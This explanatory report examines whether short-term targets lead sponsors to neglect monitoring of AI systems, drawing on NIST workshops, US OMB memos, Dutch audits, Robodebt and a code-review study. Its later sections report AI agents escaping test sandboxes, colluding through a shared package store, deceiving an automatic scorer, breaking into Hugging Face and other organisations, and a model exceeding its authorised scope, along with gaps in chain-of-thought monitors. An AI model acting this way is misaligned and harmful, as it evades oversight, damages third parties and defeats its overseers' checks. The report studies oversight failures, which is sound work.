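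According to one paper that Rao and colleagues quote, the correct answers needed to check a system's decisions are often late, expensive or unavailable in production. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved away from it.

A threshold set on total refusals can miss a fault that affects only a small share of claims. Suppose Larkfield's agent handles 800 claims a week and normally refuses 10%, or 80. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 8.5 (the standard deviation), so Larkfield sets an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or about 105. Then, in a week when 80 of the 800 claims are for flood damage, the agent wrongly refuses 30% of the flood claims on top of the usual refusals. The total rises by 24 to 104, which is too low to trigger the alarm.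 If Larkfield tracked flood claims separately, it would expect 8 refusals and set the alarm at about 16, so that week's 32 refusals would trigger it.

Participants also commonly complained about cost, and suggested that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of it. They said that long tasks by AI agents especially strained resources. For a sponsor like Larkfield, computing is unlikely to be the main expense. If the claims agent cost €50,000 a quarter to run, OpenAI's ratio of 20% would add €10,000. Most of the €40,000 that Larkfield spends on monitoring in the earlier example pays for staff time, which cheaper models will not reduce much as long as somebody has to phone customers and inspect kitchens.

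Fragmented logs, a more technical problem, can make monitoring impossible however much a sponsor spends. When several agents handle one claim, as at Allianz in Australia, the policy check, the weather lookup and the payment may each leave a record in a different system. Participants said logging across distributed infrastructure was difficult, and according to one of the papers, communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of every agent at the same instant. Larkfield could avoid much of this by attaching the claim number and the time to every action from the start, which would be much easier than adding them later.

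Sponsors also have trouble hiring people who can run the monitoring, or training the staff they have. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Buying a monitoring product only partly solves this. Participants did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and somebody still has to decide what the tool should look for, which depends heavily on the task. A monitor that checks claims decisions, for example, would be little help with an agent that sets premiums. One participant said their organisation could not easily build a shared monitoring platform because every use case had its own way of generating metrics.

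Sponsors may not know which AI systems they are using. Participants mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which leave nothing in the company's logs, and outside applications that handle company data in ways nobody can see. Suppliers also add AI features to products a firm already has. Larkfield could monitor every decision its claims agent makes and still not know that an adjuster pastes difficult files into a chatbot at home.

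Customer feedback could fill some of the gaps. One participant expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. That would make surveys a poor way to estimate an error rate but a reasonable way to find errors, since Larkfield most needs to hear from unhappy customers. Surveys would still miss customers who assume the refusal was correct and give up.

Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They wondered whether to monitor on a fixed schedule, after particular events, or both. Both seem right for Larkfield, because a weekly sample would catch slow changes, while a flood or a new model version should prompt a check the same day. Participants said that suppliers release updates so quickly that firms struggle to make sure they can monitor new features before using them. If Larkfield's developer updates the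 model on a Monday and the next sample is due on Friday, the agent will have decided several hundred claims by then.

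## How do governments oversee the AI systems they commission?

Public bodies have the same trouble with logs, alerts and model updates as private firms, but the people affected can't switch to another provider. Suppose a national benefits agency buys an agent like Larkfield's to decide who gets emergency payments after a flood. A dissatisfied Larkfield customer can buy next year's policy from another insurer, but a flood victim who needs public money can apply only to that agency, so it won't lose her to a competitor if it treats her badly.

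The chain of delegation is also longer. Citizens elect a legislature, which passes a budget. A minister hands the programme to an agency, and the agency buys a system from a vendor, which may itself rent the model from a developer. News of a problem has to travel back up this chain through people who might prefer not to deliver it. If four officials in a row each pass on bad news 70% of the time, only about 24% of it reaches the top.

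An agency's targets usually come from its budget and its minister. If the finance ministry has already counted on savings from the agent, suspending it leaves a budget gap. Checks that save money are also much easier to defend than others. The US agency that runs Medicare has about 500 fraud investigators for 4 to 5 million claims a day, so it uses AI models to flag suspicious ones. It reported a return of $14 for every $1 spent on fraud prevention, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). Checking for wrongful refusals, by contrast, only adds to an agency's costs, as it would to Larkfield's.

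Governments have auditors, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees, and they publish far more about their AI systems than most firms do. Outsiders therefore know more about failures in government systems than in firms' systems, but this does not mean that governments monitor their systems less well.

### Competence and control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply principal-agent theory to public administration. They draw on the tension between competence and control described by the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and colleagues. A principal wants a capable agent, but an agent that knows far more than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule.

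Wuttke and colleagues expect this tension to cause three problems when the agent is an AI system. Officials may be unable to tell how it reaches its decisions (assessability). They may lose the staff and skills needed to manage without it (dependency). And people may have no practical way to challenge its decisions (contestability). These problems can arise even if the system has no selfish motives. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success", because early gains in speed and cost encourage governments to rely more heavily on AI before the problems become obvious.

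Dependence on an AI system matters most for monitoring, because monitoring includes the power to act on the findings. Suppose a benefits agency had 100 caseworkers who decided 1,000 claims a week, and it kept only ten of them after buying an AI agent. If it suspended the agent for four weeks, about 3,600 claims would pile up. The agency's head would still have the authority to switch the agent off, but she would need very strong evidence before she dared to do so.

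The theory's standard model assumes a single principal who sets the terms, which fits governments poorly. Wuttke and colleagues give that role to policymakers and senior administrators, but also describe the public as the ultimate principal. Officials and the public may disagree about what to check. For example, a minister could be satisfied with an agent that meets its savings target by wrongly refusing people.

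Wuttke and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose whether each description had the work done by people, by an AI system with clear benefits, or by the same AI system with one of the three problems added.

Participants' average trust in government was 3.21 on a seven-point scale when they read about human officials and 3.71 when they read only about the benefits of AI. Their sense that people were losing control over government was also 0.36 points higher in the AI case. Adding any of the three problems pushed trust below the level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 for human officials to 5.43 for dependency, 5.36 for contestability and 5.43 for assessability. Between 65.6% and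 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI after reading about one of these problems.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. In the tax example, the human office was slow and made occasional careless mistakes, while in the dependency version the tax authority had laid off its auditors and could no longer find the cause of systematic errors. Some of the drop in trust is probably a reaction to a badly run office, and the experiment didn't include a human office run as badly. The descriptions were also hypothetical, and the study measured what citizens think, not whether agencies monitor their systems.

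Still, the results suggest that an agency gains trust by advertising how fast its AI system is and loses trust by admitting that nobody can check it. Officials who expect this reaction have a reason not to publish what monitoring finds, and perhaps not to monitor the system at all.

### What US agencies have to do

On 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and memo M-25-22 on how they buy it. Neither covers AI that forms part of a national security system.

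OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) reserves its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety, or access to public services. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this category replaces two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affects rights and one for AI that affects safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets federal benefits, so the flood-payment agent would count.

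OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems after deployment, through testing and periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context of use. A flood is a change of context, so a careful agency would check its agent again when the flood claims began to arrive. But OMB's requirements, like NIST's six categories, don't cover the system's objective.

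Before an agency deploys a system, someone there who did not help develop it must review an assessment of its likely effects, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature could make it harder to blame the vendor later. When appropriate, people affected by a decision must also be able to get a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these rules, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

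Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the rules if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". But the officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary of the reasons.

The chief AI officer is also supposed to both promote AI in her agency and oversee its compliance with the rules, and these tasks may compete. Adoption is easy to count, because most agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, but nobody has a comparable number for the quality of monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that she will shift her effort towards adoption if her career depends on the count, though this is not a finding about actual officers.

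### Buying a system that the agency can check

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) addresses the problem of agencies renting models that only the vendor can examine. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every three or six months. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to run these evaluations, and the contract cannot stop officials from telling colleagues how the vendor runs its own tests.

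Hidden test data are a sensible way to catch systems that do well only on cases they have already seen. But the paperwork agent would still pass unless the agency included enough valid claims without receipts in those data.

A new version of the model could also decide about 10,000 claims between quarterly tests, at 800 claims a week. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to restore the old version if the new one falls short. It asks agencies only to consider requiring advance notice of new features.

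OMB also requires agencies that want to pay vendors for performance to first consider carefully whether the measures are good proxies for the results they want. This is sensible, but OMB doesn't require the same check of the targets that agencies set for their own managers.

The purchasing rules cover contracts from solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew or extend them. An agency with a long contract from 2024 might therefore have no right to test its system for years.

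Both memos still seem to be in force. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied M-25-21 to federal hiring in August 2026, and OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) described M-25-22 as current guidance in May. OMB added contract terms for language models in a later memo, M-26-04, which mainly concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), vendors that did not develop the model may have to disclose the instructions, filters and extra training they added. An agency could use this information to work out whether the vendor or the developer caused a fault.

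Agencies also need records to check. The National Archives advises in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Output may become a record if officials rely on it in a decision, but agencies can destroy some AI records once they no longer need them or have produced a later version. An agency that wants to investigate late appeals may therefore have to keep its agent's logs for longer than the guidance requires.

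### Who decides that a system is high-impact?

An agency's duty to monitor an AI system depends on how the agency classifies it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM's guidance generally does not treat AI as high-impact when it summarises applications or helps to evaluate applicants, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying record and makes the decision. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact and the monitoring rules apply.

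This distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to maintain in practice because OPM also wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. If a job attracts 300 applicants, spending ten minutes on each application would take 50 hours, while spending one minute on each AI summary would take five. An official under pressure may start to rely on the summaries, and the system would then become high-impact without anybody changing its classification. Somebody would have to monitor the officials to detect this change.

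Staff cuts add to the pressure. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That is one official's view, but OPM relies on human review to exempt these systems from the stricter rules.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given its chief AI officer even more discretion. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so they should not override M-25-21. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s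 updated AI policy*. He objected that the privacy and civil rights offices have no independent review of waivers, that the department need not notify Congress or the public, and that waivers never expire.

### Did agencies comply?

After the April 2026 deadline, journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done about their high-impact systems. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The agencies' statements did not always make clear whether they had complied.

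| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its published inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had no active high-risk uses that broke the rules | One high-impact use |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols still in development; independent review not finished |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
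| State | It had decommissioned no AI uses | One high-impact pilot now retired; no information about appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate any use | No risk levels |

Veterans Affairs also moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. The department may have stopped using systems it could not yet justify, which would suggest that the rules worked, or it may only have relabelled them. The inventory alone does not show which. Completed fields are also weak evidence, because they show that somebody has described a monitoring process but not how many decisions anyone reviewed or what they found.

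The inventories are a rough guide to how much AI agencies have to oversee. Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up 69% from 2,133 the year before, according to *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026). More than a quarter of the increase came from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA attributed this to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Agencies also differ widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose. The lists leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that early editions were full of inconsistencies.

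Official auditors have found more basic gaps. M-25-21 required large agencies to have a board overseeing AI within 90 days, by July 2025. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still calling on the agency to set up such a board and to classify high-impact uses better.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Department of Defense, which reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. In January the department adopted a strategy that prioritises speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, found that the office overseeing responsible AI had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that it define who does what in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve these issues, and how often the forum should meet.

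GAO found that the US tax authority had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, FedTech reports. They built and deployed the systems, and it isn't clear how many also monitored them. But an agency that loses its AI experts will find it harder to question a vendor's account of how a system works.

Even when an agency measures accuracy, the choice of measure can hide a problem. Veterans Affairs cut its average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81, with help from an automated system. It reported that it decided 94% of individual issues correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. These figures could easily describe the same work. If a claim contains three issues and each has an independent 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is

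0.94³ = 83%.

A manager defending the faster process would quote the first figure, while a veteran who received a wrong decision cares about the second. Neither figure shows how many of the mistakes were made by the automated system and how many by staff.

### What auditors found in the Netherlands

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit compared nine algorithms in use, from simple rules to more complex models, with basic requirements for governance, data, privacy, security and ethics. Six failed at least one requirement. The police, for example, had not checked whether their system for predicting where crime would occur was biased.

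The court followed this with *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a survey of 70 public organisations that reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and had entered only about 5% in the public register of algorithms. They did not know whether about a third of the systems already in use performed as expected. This is more direct evidence of weak monitoring than anything in the US inventories, although it relies on what the organisations reported. The survey does not explain why they had not checked. Short-term targets are one possible reason, but so are a lack of staff and the fact that many of the systems were new or low-risk.

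### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The best-documented case of a government failing to check an automated system is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used a simple rule to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. A Royal Commission published its findings on the scheme in July 2023.

The department compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, it assumed that they had earned the annual income in equal amounts each fortnight. This is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average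 A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (these figures are invented), the department would demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for details. Investigating took time, and the department managed about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department left people to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and at the scheme's peak it started about 20,000 cases a week.

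The government wanted savings for its 2015 budget, and officials expected the scheme to produce more than A$1 billion. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had already advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way appeared inconsistent with the law, which based payments on what people earned each fortnight. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 mentioned that the plan might need new legislation, but the proposal that then went to cabinet stated that it needed none. Holmes found that this misled cabinet and that Morrison had allowed it by failing to ask about the change, a finding he rejects.

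The warnings continued once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, told senior officials in early 2017 that the debts were wrong. From March of that year, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept his rulings out of public view, and it went on averaging other people's income. Holmes also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. In 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

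The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The judge in a later class action found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. According to figures given to the Royal Commission, the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

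The savings target, the missing checks and the ignored warnings reinforced one another. Human investigation had limited the number of cases, so removing it made the savings look achievable. It also removed the people who would have noticed that a debt was false. Each debt the department raised then counted towards the target, whether or not anybody owed the money. Officials could treat a successful appeal as one person's problem, but admitting that the method was unlawful would have meant giving up savings already in the budget. Four people held the human services portfolio while the scheme ran, so most of the ministers who dealt with the consequences had not approved it. Holmes wrote of how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

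Robodebt had no learned objective. Anyone could have worked out by hand what its rule would do to a person with irregular earnings, and several people did, so better tools for looking inside a model would not have helped. The case is therefore strong evidence that a sponsor under pressure can neglect a fault it is able to see, but no evidence about AI systems with hidden goals. It is also a single case, and it led to a Royal Commission because it went so badly wrong.

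In the United States, OMB's memo M-25-21 would not cover a scheme like this, because OMB excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An agency that adopted the same formula today would have no duty under the memo to monitor it.

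## Is there evidence that targets have led sponsors to neglect oversight?

In the Robodebt scheme, a savings target displaced the checks on an automated system, but that system did not use AI. A case showing the same for AI would need evidence of a short-term target, evidence of neglected oversight, and evidence that the target caused the neglect. There is good evidence of targets and some evidence of weak oversight. There is much less evidence that the targets caused the weak oversight, and the most direct comes from a newspaper report about internal OpenAI emails.

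### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by counting merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

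*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled over ten months.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
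| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before the mandate, it had about 310 at the end, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Human reviewers commented on about 39 of the earlier 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so the total amount of careful reviewing increased. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

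The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. Careful review continued at about the same level but did not grow with the work, whereas the simplest form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that people abandon the task nobody measures.

Whether this counts as neglect depends on how good the AI reviewers were, which He and colleagues could not measure directly. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code is getting harder to maintain.

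How much the target contributed is also unclear. Output rose by only about 10% around the date of the mandate. Most of the growth came after individual developers started using AI, and it increased as they used AI more. The mandate encouraged many of them to start, but He and colleagues did not estimate its separate effect on output, and they only described the trends in review. Engineers might have overwhelmed their reviewers even if they had taken up AI without a target.

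Studies of open-source software suggest that review can be limited for reasons other than targets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Neither study measured targets, so they can't show that targets are harmless.

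The company's measure did not show the change in review. The extra output was probably real, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. An executive who watched only the number of merged pull requests would have seen a success and had no reason to ask who was still reviewing the code.

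The target in this case is clear, and the share of work that people check has clearly fallen, but there is no proof that the target caused the fall. The case also concerns code review, which can find faults in an AI system's output without anyone examining what objective the system is in effect pursuing.

### What practitioners say about pressure

Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops blamed incentives. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring, and quote one participant who complained of a "move fast and break things" mindset even where mistakes have serious consequences. Others said developers and sponsors lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people, and that vendors need customers willing to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

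Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. They also worried about the "streetlight effect", which means searching where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Both could happen at a sponsor that wants to monitor its system. Larkfield might check thousands of ordinary claims because their files are complete, and hardly look at the flood claims.

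These remarks are anonymous testimony, not measurements. Nobody quoted on the subject describes a specific target that displaced a specific check, and it is often unclear whether the speakers mean their own organisation or the industry in general.

Some of the testimony suggests a cause other than targets. One participant said that compliance had become so burdensome that months could pass before an organisation approved a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. In that case, the obstacle to learning how a system behaves in use is too much procedure. Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with a system as it reaches more users. A sponsor with no short-term targets could have either problem.

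### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

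The agents communicated through a shared internal store of software packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
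| 5 July | The package store had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests connected with the store | OpenAI stopped the evaluation that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, about eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nearly eight days before the alert. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in.

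OpenAI was monitoring its networks, but the monitors that read its agents' chains of thought concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as ExploitGym. Closer reading of the research work could have revealed part of the evidence, because the agents did little to hide their intentions. OpenAI later found that their chains of thought were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

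OpenAI had a legitimate reason to run these tests with some safeguards off, since a safeguard that blocks attacks would hide how capable the model is. But a monitor that only read the transcripts and raised an alarm would not have affected the measurement. Reading them all would have been hard, though. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyse them.

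The failure on 27 June was of a different kind. Responders investigated, found that the agents were using the store as a message board, and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

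None of this happened in production use. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged much of the dangerous activity. In its preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. If OpenAI is right, the incident is evidence of weak oversight in a developer's research, but we can infer much less from it about how customers' agents are monitored.

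### Did a deadline cause it?

OpenAI's technical report does not list a deadline as a cause, and it gives very little insight into why staff acted as they did. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this gap in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. METR's investigation cannot fill it, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations two days after discovering the compromise, which could suggest that it was in a hurry, but could equally mean that the engineers thought they had fixed the problem.

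The evidence that a deadline contributed to the neglect comes from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols.

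This is the only account of the incident that includes a target, neglect and a stated link between them. If it is accurate, people who could have strengthened the monitoring heard a specific warning and gave the release date as their reason for going ahead. That is much stronger evidence that a target led to neglect than the fact that OpenAI was busy.

The account still has important gaps. The employees are unnamed, and although the newspaper saw messages, only the employees' word supports the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The account also does not establish that the monitoring they wanted would have detected this attack. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release date does not directly explain why anyone would rush its testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. A deadline for one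 model could have weakened the oversight of both if they shared testing systems and staff, but nobody has shown this.

OpenAI's spokesman told the newspaper that the company is committed to safety and takes security concerns seriously. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve its security practices faster.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, criticised the company under his own name in an essay for The Atlantic. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he describes an approach that deals with problems only once they appear. He says the company was moving so fast that changing this from within would have been next to impossible. His account supports the idea that speed crowds out safety work, but it describes a culture and doesn't identify a check that someone skipped to meet a deadline.

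Incidents of this kind are also hard to use as evidence. If every leading AI developer works to tight release dates, all their incidents will happen under a deadline, whether or not deadlines make incidents more likely. Estimating the effect of deadlines would require comparing these developers with similar ones that had more time, or comparing periods when the same developer was under more and less pressure.

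### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of its agents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly. The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

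The disclosure came about three months after the earliest of these evaluations, but Anthropic may have detected the breaches much sooner. The immediate cause of the breaches was a faulty set-up. A company in a hurry is more likely to make such mistakes and less likely to catch them, but careful companies make them too, and the news agency did not attribute this one to a deadline. Like the Hugging Face attack, these breaches happened in testing.

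DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which AI systems escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Similar failures at four companies make it less likely that OpenAI's problems came only from its own managers. The companies might all be under the same competitive pressure, or they might all have underestimated what their newest models could do, and the incidents fit both explanations equally well.

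METR wants developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the AI system and how training and deployment produced them. The answers would help a sponsor understand an agent's internal objective. But investigators would also have to examine people's motives to find out whether a target caused the neglect. They would need to know who saw each warning, what those people were working towards that week, and what they would have lost by stopping.

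### Evidence from older industries

Researchers have had much longer to study how financial targets affect other kinds of safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, examined injury records from American workplaces alongside how each firm's profits compared with stock market analysts' forecasts. Firms that met the forecast or only just beat it had significantly higher rates of injury and illness than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably.

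This pattern is hard to explain without the target. Firms that beat the forecast comfortably did not have more accidents, as they should have if more work alone were the cause. A firm that finishes just above the forecast is more likely to have strained to get there. Caskey and Ozel found signs of that strain in heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

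The relationship was stronger where unions had less presence, where workers' compensation premiums depended less on past claims, and among firms that did less business with the government. Targets seem to do more harm when fewer people can penalise the firm for it. That fits the argument that insurance would encourage Larkfield to monitor its agent only if the premium depended on the monitoring.

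These firms' forecasts were not randomly assigned, so something else could explain part of the difference. Injuries are also a result of poor safety, so they measure only indirectly how much anyone checked. Even so, this is better evidence of a causal link than any of the AI cases, because it compares many firms under different amounts of pressure.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at American public companies, for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even if the delay cost the firm some value.

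These answers reveal a motive, which accident records don't, and the executives had little to gain by inventing it. But they were describing what they would do, which may differ from what they did. Maintenance is probably the closest of these categories to monitoring an AI agent, since skipping either saves money now and may cause trouble much later.

The effect may be larger for AI because American employers generally have to record serious injuries at work, whereas no similar rule requires Larkfield to count the flood victims it wrongly turned away. If managers take risks with harm that appears in official records, they may take more with harm that nobody records. But storing and screening an AI agent's actions is cheaper than supervising people in a factory, so managers save less by cutting it. Researchers have not yet tested which of these differences matters more.

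### When firms gave up short-term gains

AI companies have also made expensive decisions to slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and of models derived from that model. In August it imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got past internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

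These decisions rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which a company with a deadline always puts the deadline first. They are weaker evidence of what companies do before anything goes wrong. Larkfield's operations manager neglected monitoring while a loss was only a possibility. Once a loss has happened and everyone knows about it, ignoring the problem can have serious consequences for her. She might therefore neglect the agent for two years and then suspend it the day after a scandal.

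OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against neglect. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company found the problem itself and gave up a release date it presumably cared about. But its safety record was under close public scrutiny at the time, so the case does not show how it would have acted a year earlier.

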